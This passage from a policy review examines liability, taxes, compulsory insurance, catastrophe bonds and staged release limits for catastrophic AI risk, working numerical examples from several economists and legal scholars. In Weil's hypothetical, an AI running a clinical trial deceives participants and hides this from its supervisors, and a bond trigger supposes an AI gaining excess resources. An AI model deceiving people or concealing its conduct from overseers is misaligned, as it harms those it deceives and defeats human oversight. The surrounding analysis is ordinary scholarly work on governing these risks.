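But the possibility of bankruptcy also slightly encourages precautions by lowering their effective cost, since a firm that goes bankrupt would have lost the money it spent on them anyway. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, credits this point to the economist T. Randolph Beard and agrees with Shavell that the effect matters less when the harm is less likely. In the example, the discount is 1 percent of $30 million, or $300,000.

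Some AI developers could pay a $10 billion judgment without being ruined. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company, and finds that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay that much themselves. He thinks some smaller developers might not be able to. But Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. If an AI system helped someone cause a similar pandemic, no developer could pay for the damage.

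### Charging before the accident

A corrective tax avoids the problem because the firm pays a smaller amount every year instead of a single sum it cannot afford. In the example, the tax would be $200 million a year without the precaution and $100 million with it. The firm would save $100 million by spending $30 million, so it would buy the precaution. It would also shut the system down if the system earned only $80 million a year. The state could instead keep liability and base the tax only on the $9 billion of harm that the firm could never pay for. The tax would then be $180 million without the precaution and $90 million with it, and the precaution would still save the firm about $100 million in combined tax and expected damages.

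If the state cannot tell whether the firm has taken the precaution, it will charge $200 million either way. The tax will then limit the activity without encouraging care, as a flat charge per mile does.

The state must also estimate how much the precaution lowers the chance of disaster, but the estimate can be rough. The firm buys the precaution as long as the tax falls by more than $30 million, so the state could underestimate the benefit by a factor of three and the firm would still buy it. If the state thought the precaution lowered the chance of disaster only from 2 to 1.8 percent, the tax would fall by $20 million and the firm would not buy it. An error of that size is easy to make for a system that has never caused a disaster.

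### Punitive damages for smaller accidents

The law professor Gabriel Weil doubts that a government could set such a tax for AI. Much as Shavell did for accidents in general, Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that a tax suits pollution such as carbon dioxide but liability suits AI. He thinks it is hard to estimate how much a developer's decision adds to the risk, but that victims can often trace the harm to a particular system.

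Since ordinary damages cannot cover a catastrophe, Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal the risk of one. He imagines an AI system running a clinical trial that deceives people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, $10 million in all. The court finds that deploying such a system also carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Each participant would therefore receive another $20 million in punitive damages.

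That award equals the expected harm, but it makes the developer account for all of that harm only if the smaller failure was certain to happen. If the failure had a one-in-ten chance of happening, a developer deciding whether to deploy the system would expect to pay only $200 million in punitive damages. The award would have to be $20 billion to make up the difference, and many developers could not pay that either. The firm with $1 billion escapes $180 million a year under ordinary liability. For it to face that amount, accidents that reveal the risk would have to occur in at least 18 percent of years, and each would have to cost the firm everything it owns.

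Weil accepts that his plan works badly if such warnings are unlikely. It could also fail if the cheapest ways to prevent small accidents do little to prevent catastrophes. Chen and Hua found the same problem with raising damages for ordinary accidents. A jury could correct this by awarding less against a developer that had reduced the risk of catastrophe, but only if it could recognise the reduction.

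The jury has to estimate the 0.2 percent, which Weil calls a formidable challenge. He replies that any policy for reducing AI risk depends on such an estimate, and that a jury makes it after seeing how a particular system failed, while a regulator has to make it beforehand. This is an advantage, but only for systems that have already failed in a way somebody noticed. Another obstacle is that American courts usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and are reluctant to award a high multiple of the actual harm. In Weil's example the multiple would be 200. He thinks state courts or legislatures could change both rules.

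### Negligence when bankruptcy is possible

Weil favors strict liability, partly because it spares courts from deciding how careful a developer should have been. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) argues that negligence gives better incentives when a harm could bankrupt the developer. Suppose a company worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in one of two ways. Each has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, but the disaster would do $5 trillion of damage under the more profitable release and $1 trillion under the other. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the company, so it chooses the more profitable release. Under negligence, the company might owe nothing if it chose the safer release, because a jury could find that it took reasonable care.

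In another of his examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets might cause $200 billion of harm and can choose between three safety programmes. For each programme, the table shows the sum of its cost and the expected harm or damages, in millions of dollars.

| Programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Total cost to society | Developer's cost, strict liability | Developer's cost, negligence, court requires advanced | Developer's cost, negligence, court requires comprehensive |
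|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,010 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 | 50 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 400 | 205 | 200 | 200 |

The comprehensive programme is best for society, but under strict liability the developer chooses the basic one. Under negligence, the developer adopts the advanced programme if it expects courts to require it, because doing so removes all risk of having to pay. Ramakrishnan writes that negligence also gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme. By these figures, the incentive is too weak, because if courts require the comprehensive programme, the developer would rather spend $10 million on the basic one and accept a 1 percent chance of losing $5 billion. Courts would therefore get more safety by requiring the advanced programme than by requiring the comprehensive one.

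*On the Judgment Proof Problem* gives a different ranking. It finds that negligence leads to more care when precautions take effort, but that strict liability does when they cost money, as a developer's mostly do. This is probably because of the discount Beard noticed, which a firm loses under negligence if being careful lets it keep its assets after an accident. When the chance of disaster is 1 percent or less, the discount is too small to change the developer's choices in the table.

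Another of Weil's objections to negligence is that if nobody knows how to prevent a model's dangerous behaviour, a court cannot name a precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan answers that a court can find that releasing the model was itself negligent. He cites a 2014 Pennsylvania case that held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. If courts treated AI models this way, negligence would control whether a dangerous model reaches the market, which the standard economic account says it cannot do.

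### Compulsory insurance

A government can also require the firm to buy liability insurance. If the firm in the first example must have $10 billion of cover, an insurer that understands the risk will charge at least $200 million a year without the precaution and $100 million with it. The premium works like the tax, except that the insurer estimates the risk and loses its own money if the estimate is wrong.

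Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken it when they cannot. In the example, an insurer that can't observe the precaution charges the same premium whether or not the firm takes it. The fully insured firm loses nothing in a disaster, so the precaution no longer saves it even the $10 million it saved without insurance.

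Shavell also studied rules that require a minimum level of assets. A $10 billion requirement would keep the $1 billion firm out of the market even if its system earned $500 million a year, far more than the $130 million it costs society. But Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, found that the most extreme quantity limit, a complete ban, can be the best policy for parties that cannot pay for all the harm they cause, when those parties control the size of the harm instead of its probability. A firm with $1 billion gains nothing by reducing a possible harm from $10 billion to $5 billion, since it would lose $1 billion either way.

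Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, says insurers are likely to reduce harm only if firms already take too little care and the insurer's checks outweigh the carelessness that insurance encourages. He thinks insurers are most likely to reduce harm from rare disasters that hurt outsiders, who cannot put pressure on a firm as its customers can. Insurers also work harder to reduce losses for a few large clients than for many small ones.

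Trout adds that liability should be clear and strict. If it depends on fault, an insurer may find it cheaper to help a client avoid blame than to prevent harm, and he cites research on cyber insurers that hired lawyers who buried damaging information. This conflicts with Ramakrishnan's case for negligence, but that case applies when the developer would go bankrupt and nobody would cover the shortfall, whereas Trout's applies when an insurer has promised to pay.

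Trout would therefore require insurance only from a few leading developers, and only for named catastrophes. They would need cover of about $2 billion or more, without the usual exclusions for risks such as biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure. With so much at stake, an insurer would have to study the systems beforehand instead of waiting to learn from claims. Trout would also forbid developers from using a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because a captive would do little to challenge the parent's judgement.

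For the firm in the example, $2 billion of cover would be barely enough to justify the precaution, which costs $30 million. The precaution would cut a fair premium from $40 million to $20 million and reduce the firm's expected loss of its own assets by $10 million, for a total saving of $30 million.

Insurers may also refuse to sell the cover. From conversations with insurers, Trout expects a few might offer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover, for 6 to 10 percent of that amount a year, but the market would probably fail much beyond $500 million. He wants governments to encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and to threaten to make insurance companies cover the risk jointly if developers don't form one. Without either arrangement, compulsory insurance would amount to a ban, and Trout thinks stopping AI development for lack of insurance would be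 a failure. Weil, who also proposes compulsory insurance, accepts that a developer should not deploy a dangerous system if neither an insurer nor its investors will back it.

Past disasters suggest that insurers can price risks they know about. In 2017, the WannaCry and NotPetya cyberattacks caused about $3 billion in insured losses, but Trout reports that American cyber insurers' losses that year came to only 32.4 percent of their premiums. In the Covid-19 pandemic, life insurers coped fairly well because they had planned for epidemics, while property insurers lost heavily because they had not realised how exposed they were. A leading AI developer could cause harm that insurers have planned for or harm that they have overlooked. Trout accepts that insurers will struggle to tell a careful developer from a careless one, and may have to set premiums by the size of the business and the industries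 it serves. Such premiums would discourage developers from doing too much, but would not make them more careful.

### What insurers covered at the end of 2025

Few insurance policies mentioned AI when Trout wrote in December 2025. Brokers expected existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far, such as those from false information or copied text. A developer's policy for professional errors might pay if its agent put a bug in a customer's software, and a general liability policy might pay if a product containing the agent injured someone. A few insurers had begun to offer explicit AI cover.

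Other insurers were excluding AI from their policies. Trout cited a November 2025 report that Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for insurers, was about to introduce exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. He expected small losses to remain mostly insured unless such exclusions became common.

Catastrophes were largely uninsured because almost all policies excluded warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and capped the payment for any single claim. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, January 2026) reported that the market could not provide liability insurance for extreme AI disasters, because insurers had no stable record of losses and one disaster might exceed any insurer's capital.

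### The cost of insuring an injury twice

*Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (Geistfeld, 2026) objects that strict liability makes people pay twice for insurance. Many victims already have health insurance or other cover. If developers become liable for every injury their systems cause, they buy insurance for the same losses and pass the cost on through higher prices. Geistfeld concludes that strict liability could leave people worse off even if it prevents some injuries.

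Suppose injuries from an AI product cost $10 per customer per year, and strict liability would reduce this to $8. Shavell cites estimates that legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive. At one dollar, compensating all the victims through the courts would add $8 in overheads, which customers would pay to prevent $2 of harm.

This is a strong objection to strict liability for common injuries that people already insure against. It is weaker against Trout's plan, which applies only to rare catastrophes and leaves everyday injuries to existing law. A tax avoids the duplication, and so does Shavell's proposal to pay damages to the state.

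### Making rivals pay the shortfall

Friedman proposes that if one leading developer cannot pay for a catastrophe, the others should pay the rest. The government would set each developer's share using a formula based on its riskiness, with measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. He takes the idea from the funds through which American insurers cover a failed insurer's customers.

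If the firm with $1 billion causes $10 billion of harm and has five rivals of equal size, each rival owes $1.8 billion of the remaining $9 billion. The precaution would save each rival $18 million in expected payments, or $90 million altogether. The firm needs only another $20 million to make the precaution worthwhile, so the rivals could profitably pay for it together. No rival would pay alone, because it would spend $20 million to save $18 million. At least two would have to share the cost, and each would prefer to leave it to the others. Coase's doubts about bargaining apply too, though six companies can negotiate far more easily than a robotaxi firm and all the pedestrians in a city.

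Friedman expects developers to watch each other, share safety research and agree on common precautions, and he suggests an exemption from competition law to allow this. But they would have to judge the safety of systems that their rivals have good reason to keep secret. The proposed formula also measures care poorly, since a developer that isolates its system properly uses about as much computing power as one that does not.

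Sharing the cost could make a developer more careless, so Friedman would normally make rivals pay only after the responsible firm had exhausted its assets. He would consider an exception for a firm close to an important safety discovery, for example by treating the rivals' payments as a loan. A developer that expected such an exception would have less to lose than under ordinary liability. The plan also depends on the rivals having enough money, and a major AI disaster would probably reduce the value of all of them just when they had to pay.

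### Catastrophe bonds

AI Frontiers proposes covering losses that a developer can't pay with catastrophe bonds, which insurers already sell to investors to cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which keeps it in safe assets, and receive a high annual payment. If a defined disaster happens, some or all of their money goes towards the losses. An AI developer would make the annual payments, which would depend on an independent index of its safety.

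The proposal assumes an expected loss of 2 percent a year and adds four to six times that amount because the risk is so uncertain. A developer would therefore pay 10 to 14 percent of the cover each year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would provide $350 million to $500 million, at most 5 percent of the harm in the example. According to AI Frontiers, the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

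Investors charge extra for uncertainty, which makes the incentive stronger than the small amount of cover suggests. If they charge the expected loss plus five times that amount, a developer pays 12 percent of the cover each year when the chance of disaster is 2 percent, and 6 percent when it is 1 percent. With $100 million of cover, the precaution reduces the developer's payments by $6 million a year, six times the reduction in the investors' expected losses. The firm in the example would still need about $333 million of cover for the precaution to pay for itself, and that cover would cost $40 million a year before the precaution was taken.

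All of this depends on the index. To build it, independent testers would have to estimate how much each precaution reduces the risk. AI Frontiers suggests that groups that already test AI models could provide the basis for it. Investors would check the index by deciding what price to accept, but they have no record of AI catastrophes to compare it with.

The bond must also specify what counts as a disaster. Paying only after a court awards damages is accurate but slow. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, is quick, but the payment may not match the harm. If payment depends on total losses across the industry, nobody has to prove which developer was responsible, but each developer has less reason to be careful.

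### Rules before release, and harms after which no court sits

Ramakrishnan concludes that no version of liability is enough for the most advanced AI, partly because it discourages developers from learning about their own risks. A safety test can help prove that a developer was careful, but it can also give victims evidence that the developer knew of the danger. Liability can even encourage developers to let anyone download a model, which is riskier than running it only on their own servers. Victims will find it harder to prove which model a criminal used if it was downloaded, whereas a developer's server logs may show that the criminal used its model.

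A tax or premium based on estimated risk can also discourage a developer from looking for new dangers, because it may have to pay more if it finds one. The state could reduce this problem by charging a high rate until the developer shows that its system is safer than assumed, provided that someone independent checks the evidence.

Ramakrishnan also warns that, after causing a disaster, a developer might take harmful gambles before a court makes it pay. Suppose the firm with $1 billion expects a $10 billion judgment. It is considering a project with a 10 percent chance of earning $12 billion and a 90 percent chance of doing another $5 billion of harm. On average, the project's harm would far exceed its earnings. But the firm is about to lose everything anyway, and the project offers a 10 percent chance of ending up with $3 billion.

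He considers extra damages for developers that fail to investigate risks or hire independent auditors, and personal liability for their directors, but doubts that these would be enough. He wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce the risks, and to let officials or independent experts check their work before anyone is hurt. He had suggested in a 2024 newspaper article that detailed regulation of AI might be premature.

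Weil replies that regulators know less about AI than developers do and can mostly enforce only existing precautions. He argues that nobody knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe, so developers need a reason to look for new methods, and that strict liability gives them one. But liability gives them no reason to look for ways to prevent harm beyond what they could pay, unless something else makes them pay in advance. A government can require outside checks and also impose liability.

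Weil accepts that the worst disasters could leave no working legal system to award damages. Developers would therefore have to pay for such a risk beforehand, but a private insurer will not charge for all of it. If a policy pays at most $2 billion, the insurer loses the same amount whether the disaster costs $2 billion or $2 trillion, so it charges only for the first $2 billion. Bond investors can likewise lose only what they put in. Weil's punitive damages could cover the larger risk if a smaller accident revealed it in time. Trout suggests that the government could charge developers premiums for disasters that nobody can insure. He compares these premiums to a Pigouvian tax. He adds that precautions against insurable disasters should also reduce the risk of worse ones, to the extent that the two are related.

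The government would then have to estimate the risk without any comparable accident to learn from. If a disaster would cost $10 trillion and had a one in 10,000 chance of happening each year, the charge would be $1 billion a year, which the largest developers could pay. If the chance were one in 1,000, the charge would be $10 billion a year, which would shut down many smaller developers. If the government couldn't tell which estimate was closer to the truth, its choice between them would in effect decide whether those smaller developers may operate.

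## Models of releasing a technology whose danger is uncertain

A government that cannot tell whether a risk is one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 can wait for evidence, or let a few people use the system first and see what happens. Economists have recently built several models of this choice, most of them with AI in mind. Their conclusions about taxes, liability and limits conflict because their assumptions differ about how people discover the danger, whether anyone can undo a release, and whether the developer and the regulator hold the same beliefs.

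### Adopting a technology one sector at a time

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a technology that every sector of an economy could adopt. It makes output grow faster but may be dangerous. If it is, a disaster happens at an unknown date, and some of the sectors using the technology cannot stop using it. Firms and the state start with the same estimate of the danger, which falls with each year without a disaster, regardless of how many sectors have adopted the technology.

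Evidence about the technology's danger arrives over time whether or not anyone uses it, so a sector that waits gives up some output but is less likely to get stuck with a harmful technology. The sectors where a disaster would do the least damage should adopt first. In a numerical example, the technology has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, in which case a disaster would happen after 20 years on average. Half the sectors using the technology would then be unable to stop, and the damage each year would be one to five times a sector's output. The economy should take about 40 years to adopt the technology fully if it raises growth from 2 percent a year to 2.6 percent, but almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8 percent, because a more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong.

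Firms adopt too early if they would bear only part of the damage. A yearly tax on using the technology before any disaster can correct this. For a given sector, the tax is

*τ = μλη(δ − γ)Q / (ρ − g)*

where *μ* is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, *λ* is the yearly rate at which a disaster would then arrive, and *η* is the chance that the sector could not switch back. *Q* is the sector's output with the technology, *δ* and *γ* are the damage to society and to the firm as multiples of that output, *ρ* is the discount rate, and *g* is the technology's growth rate.

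In one example, a disaster would cause damage equal to four times a sector's output, and the firm would bear half of it. With growth of 2.6 percent and a discount rate of 4 percent, the tax starts at 71 percent of output and falls to 30 percent after 20 years without a disaster. The firm then waits about 40 years before adopting, which is the right time. If firms could always switch back, *η* would be zero and so would the tax. The tax is also very sensitive to growth. At 3.8 percent growth, it starts seven times as high, at five times the sector's output, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. The example is therefore a poor guide to how many years a real government should wait.

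The tax has to differ between sectors. Suppose hospitals and social media platforms would each gain 10 from a new AI system. Hospitals would cause expected harm of 7 and bear 6 of it themselves, while platforms would cause expected harm of 20 and bear only 1. Hospitals should adopt the system now and platforms should not. A tax of 1 on hospitals and 19 on platforms achieves this. A uniform tax cannot, because without a tax platforms would come out ahead by 9 and hospitals by only 4, so any rate high enough to stop the platforms would also stop the hospitals.

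If the state cannot set a separate tax for each sector, it can ban the system on platforms for some years and leave hospitals free to choose. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some temporary ban on using the system in the riskiest sectors is always better than no regulation, provided firms bear less than the full damage. Combining the ban with a uniform tax is better still. The state needs to know roughly which sectors are riskiest, which is less than it needs to know to set the correct tax for each one.

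### Finding out by using it

*How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) shows that the case for delay is weaker if nobody learns anything in the meantime. If people can discover the harms of AI only by using it, faster adoption will generally reveal them sooner, so that society can react. This argument for faster adoption is stronger when the adoption is reversible.

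Gans uses the same kind of learning in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), where sectors choose between two rival technologies, either of which may be harmful. If a share *I* of sectors has used a technology and no harm has appeared, the probability that it is harmful falls from *μ* to

*μ(1 − I) / (1 − μI).*

The probability falls from 20 percent to 18 percent if a tenth of sectors use the technology, to 11 percent if half do, and to zero if all do. A small trial therefore provides very little information in this model.

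Gans finds that the best policy is to tax each of the two technologies at its expected harm, given the evidence so far. Under certain assumptions about research, the tax also leads scientists to divide their effort correctly between them. Some of that effort may go into the technology already known to be harmful, because improving it enough can make it worth using despite the harm.

A government may find it politically hard to tax a technology that nobody has shown to be harmful, so Gans also compares policies that apply only after proof of harm. Suppose a firm can use technology A, which is worth 20 and is known to cause 12 in harm, or technology B, which is worth 10 and has a 40 percent chance of causing 12 in harm. After subtracting the expected harm, A is worth 8 to society and B is worth 5.2, so the firm should choose A.

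A ban on A forces the firm to use B. A tax of 12 on A has the same result here, because the firm would keep 8 from A and 10 from the untaxed B. But if B were worth only 7 to the firm, it would pay the tax and use A. The ban would still force it to use B, which would then be worth only 2.2 to society. In Gans's model, the tax always does at least as well as the ban.

Liability leads the firm to choose A in both versions. The firm expects to pay 12 for A and 4.8 for B, so harm affects its choice before anyone has proved it. The firm would still choose A if it could never pay more than the 10 it earns from B, because it would then expect to pay 4 for B. A tax of 4.8 on B would work equally well, so liability is better than the tax only because Gans rules out taxing unproven harm.

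Gans limits this analysis to harms that the benefits of a sufficiently improved technology would outweigh. If the harm exceeds anything the technology could ever be worth, he accepts that the case for a ban is stronger. Liability deters the firm from choosing B here only because the firm believes B has a 40 percent chance of being harmful. A firm that put the chance at 5 percent would expect to pay 0.6 and would choose B.

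### A developer more optimistic than the regulator

Experts disagree about how dangerous AI is. Among Turing Award winners, Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about its dangers, while Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton think such fears are exaggerated. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) ask what a regulator should do if a developer is sincerely more optimistic than society and nobody can observe exactly how optimistic the developer is.

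Suppose releasing an AI agent to the whole market for one period is worth 100, all of which the developer collects from customers. Everyone agrees that a dangerous agent would do 300 of harm to outsiders and a safe one would do none. Society thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the agent is dangerous, so it expects 150 of harm. The developer puts the chance at 20 percent, so it expects 60. If the developer is liable for the harm, it expects to keep 40 and releases the agent, although society expects to lose 50. If the developer shared society's belief, liability would lead it not to release the agent.

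The state could instead charge the developer 150 in advance, based on society's estimate. That would stop a full release whatever the developer believed. But the developer can also run a trial. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that a trial may reveal how dangerous the system is, that larger trials are more likely to do so, and that the first users provide the most information. In the second period, the state can allow a full release or withdraw the system.

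To put numbers on this, let *m* be the share of the market in the trial and √*m* the chance that it settles the question. A trial on a quarter of the market then has a 50 percent chance of success. If it succeeds, there is a 50 percent chance by society's estimate that the agent proves safe, which allows a release worth 100 in the second period. If the trial fails, the agent should stay off the market. Society therefore values the trial at

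*50√m − 50m,*

where the second term is the expected loss from using the agent during the trial. The best size is 25 percent of the market, which is worth 12.5.

The developer thinks the agent is 80 percent likely to prove safe, so it values a successful trial at 80, while society values it at 50. If the tax is 150 for a full release, or 1.50 for each percent of the market, the developer runs a trial on 64 percent of the market. A rate of 1.80 would reduce this to 25 percent, but at that rate a developer who shared society's belief would test on only 10 percent. The right rate therefore depends on the developer's private belief. Asking the developer does not help, because it would pretend to be pessimistic to get the lower rate.

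The table shows the size of the trial under each policy for two kinds of developer. The value in each case is society's own estimate for both periods.

| Policy | Trial if developer expects 60 of harm | Value | Trial if developer expects 150 of harm | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | whole market | −100 | whole market | −100 |
| Liability | whole market | 0 | 25% | 12.5 |
| Flat tax of 1.50 per percent | 64% | 8 | 25% | 12.5 |
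| Flat tax of 1.80 per percent | 25% | 12.5 | 10% | 10.7 |
| Limit of 25%, then approval | 25% | 12.5 | 25% | 12.5 |

Guerreiro and colleagues recommend the policy in the last row. The regulator caps the trial at the largest size society would want. Since the developer is at least as optimistic as society, it always uses the whole allowance. The regulator then approves the agent if the evidence shows it is worth releasing, and otherwise withdraws it. Neither step requires the regulator to know what the developer believes.

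The best flat tax does almost as well as the limit. If half of developers expect 60 of harm and half expect 150, a tax rate of about 1.68 leads to trials on 34 and 13 percent of the market, respectively. The average value is 11.9, compared with 12.5 under the limit. Guerreiro and colleagues show that under the best flat tax, the second-period decision is right and only the size of the trial is wrong.

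### Whether a better tax could match the limit

Kaplow and Shavell replied to Weitzman that he had compared limits with a badly designed tax, and the same objection applies here. Guerreiro and colleagues compare their policy with a tax at a single rate per user, but they also show that a discontinuous tax gives the same result as their policy. In one version, the tax exceeds the developer's revenue unless the trial is exactly the right size.

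A much simpler schedule works in the example. Suppose the tax is 1.50 for each percent of the market up to 25 percent, and 2 for each further percent. A developer who shares society's belief stops at 25 percent because going further is not worth even 1.50 to it. A developer who is certain that the agent is safe also stops there, because going further is not worth 2 to it, and so does a developer with any belief in between. The disagreement between developer and regulator therefore undermines a tax set equal to expected harm, but not Kaplow and Shavell's claim that the best tax schedule is never worse than a limit.

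The limit does have an advantage if the developer cannot pay more in tax than it earns. Under the two-rate tax, a trial on 25 percent of the market earns the developer 25 and incurs 37.50 in tax. The tax takes all the developer's earnings whatever the size of the trial, so the developer has no financial reason to keep the trial small and tests on everyone. Guerreiro and colleagues find the same weakness in advance taxes even when the developer and society agree about the risk. A limit still works because it doesn't require the developer to pay anything.

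But to set the right limit, the regulator must know what the release is worth. If the agent were worth 160 to its users, an immediate full release would be best for society, because the expected harm is only 150. A developer facing a flat tax of 150 would go ahead, but a regulator who still thought the agent was worth 100 would limit it to a quarter of the market. Guerreiro and colleagues assume the regulator knows this value, whereas Kaplow and Shavell assume it does not.

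What counts as a good result also depends on the regulator's estimate of the danger. If the developer is right that the chance of danger is 20 percent, a full release under liability is worth 120 over the two periods and the limited trial is worth only 50. If society's estimate is right, the full release is worth 0 and the trial 12.5. Choosing the trial therefore loses 70 if the developer is right and gains 12.5 if society is right. The loss is large partly because a full release shows at once whether the agent is dangerous, and the state can withdraw it afterwards.

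### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

On April 7, 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos model but gave access only to selected partners, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The preview model had already found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Willison (2026) in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reported that Anthropic published a 244-page description of the model but no plan for a commercial release.

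Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, the restricted release of Mythos, as a real example of the trials in their model. They recall that when they first presented their work, many people found it implausible that a company would restrict a release to learn about risks to society. In the model, an unregulated developer runs such a trial only if it would suffer enough of the harm itself, and the trial is still larger than society would choose. The Mythos release is evidence that developers sometimes restrict releases voluntarily, but not that they restrict them enough.

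The Mythos trial also had a different purpose from the trial in the model. Willison reports that Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to prepare. If partners repair a flaw before attackers can find it, a later release is safer, whereas the agent in the model is equally dangerous before and after the trial. A restricted release is therefore more valuable than it is in the model. However, although a trial with trusted companies shows what a system can do, it does not show how often strangers would misuse it.

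The later releases varied both who could use the model and what they could do with it. According to mythos.one, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, with safeguards that passed high-risk requests to another model. Claude Mythos 5, released at the same time, lifted some of those safeguards for trusted partners. Neither a single limit on the number of users nor a single tax rate per user would capture this arrangement.

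### Quiet periods and a limit that moves with the evidence

A release can also go on for a long time without incident and still leave a serious risk. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that an AI agent is dangerous, and a dangerous agent has a 10 percent chance of revealing itself at each stage of its release. The chance that a dangerous agent stays quiet for ten stages is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. After ten quiet stages, the probability that the agent is dangerous is therefore

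*0.2 × 0.35 / (0.2 × 0.35 + 0.8) ≈ 0.08.*

A developer may be willing to expand when the probability that the agent is dangerous is 8 percent, even if the regulator would not be. Suppose the next expansion is worth 100 and would cause 1,500 in harm if the agent is dangerous, of which the developer would bear 1,000. The developer's expected loss is 80, which is less than the expansion is worth, so it goes ahead. The expected harm to society is 120, so it would be better to stop. With these stakes, the developer is willing to expand after eight quiet stages, but the regulator should wait for twelve.

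*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) argues for limits using a model in which a developer decides how far to push a technology that it can never take back. The developer and the regulator start with the same estimate of the danger, but the developer cares less about the risk and learns more as it goes. The regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn, or how quickly, so it looks for the policy that does best in the worst case.

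The resulting policy is a limit on expansion, with no tax below it. The regulator sets the limit where it would stop if it had only its own evidence, loosening it after good news and tightening it after bad. A developer who privately receives bad news can stop before reaching the limit. The regulator would also want to stop if it had the same information, because it is more cautious than the developer. A subsidy for expanding would make the developer less likely to stop after bad news, and a tax on expanding could make it stop too soon.

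The limit protects against the quiet stages. In the worst case, good news arrives just fast enough to keep the developer going but too slowly to justify continuing from the regulator's point of view. A fixed-rate tax gives poor protection. The state can set the rate so that the developer makes the right choice at the starting estimate of the danger, but as the developer grows more confident, it pushes the technology further than the regulator would with the same evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that more steeply rising tax schedules correct this, and they present the limit as the extreme case of such a schedule.

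A tax could solve the problem in the example above if the regulator knew how much of the harm the developer takes into account. The developer ignores 500 of the 1,500 in harm, so at an 8 percent chance of danger, the regulator would set a tax of 40 on the next expansion. The developer already expects to lose 80, so the added tax stops it. But if the developer counts only 500 of the harm, it expects to lose 40, pays the tax of 40 and still goes ahead. A tax of 120, equal to the full expected harm, would stop the developer in either case, as would a limit.

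Koh and Sanguanmoo also allow for this kind of ignorance about the developer's attitude to risk. They prove that without a hard limit, the worst possible loss grows without bound as the technology becomes more powerful, if the harm from a dangerous version grows faster than the benefit of a safe one. Small differences in caution can make the loss unbounded. In one example, the regulator has a risk aversion of 2 on a standard scale. Under a linear tax, the worst loss stays modest if the developer's risk aversion is 1.6, but has no upper bound if it is 1.4.

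These results are stronger than Weitzman's or those of Guerreiro and colleagues in one respect, because Koh and Sanguanmoo allow tax schedules of almost any shape, including ones that change with public evidence. Kaplow and Shavell's objection about badly designed taxes therefore does not apply. But while Kaplow and Shavell minimise expected cost, Koh and Sanguanmoo choose the policy whose worst case is least bad. They accept that this criterion is often a poor guide to policy, but defend it for technologies that could do extreme harm.

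The worst case matters less for a robotaxi fleet in one city, where the possible harm is bounded and crashes happen often enough to reveal most faults. The limit could also hold back a safe fleet there, because it stops a developer with excellent private evidence of safety at the same point as one who is overconfident. Koh and Sanguanmoo reply that little is lost if the regulator learns quickly, since it will soon raise the limit. They cite clinical drug trials as a case where regulators can learn reliably. They think learning about AI is often harder, because people disagree even about what a test would show.

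Koh and Sanguanmoo are sceptical of liability because a court can hold the developer to account only once people know whether the technology is dangerous, and finding out may require developing it to a scale that the policy was meant to prevent. This objection is serious for harms that stay hidden until a system is in use everywhere, but much weaker for a car that hits a pedestrian, where the harm is obvious immediately.

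### How the assumptions lead to different policies

The table sets out the main assumptions behind each policy.

| Model | Can people undo a release? | How people learn | Beliefs about the danger | Taxes considered | Recommended policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Not in some sectors | Time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology | Shared | Separate rates by sector, or one rate for all | Separate rates; otherwise temporary bans in the riskiest sectors |
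| Gans | Yes | By using the technology | Shared | Tax on expected harm, or only on proven harm | Tax on expected harm; otherwise liability |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | Yes | From a trial, with the first users teaching the most | Developer more optimistic | Mainly one rate per user | Limited trial, then approval or withdrawal |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | No | As the technology advances, with the developer learning more | Shared at first, then different | Almost any schedule | No marginal tax up to a limit that moves with evidence |

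Adoption is slow in Acemoglu and Lensman's model because use is irreversible and evidence about the danger arrives whether or not anyone uses the technology. If people learned only by using the technology, a complete delay would teach them nothing. The model's temporary bans arise for a different reason. The state cannot set a separate tax rate for each sector, and if it could set the right rates, it would not need a ban.

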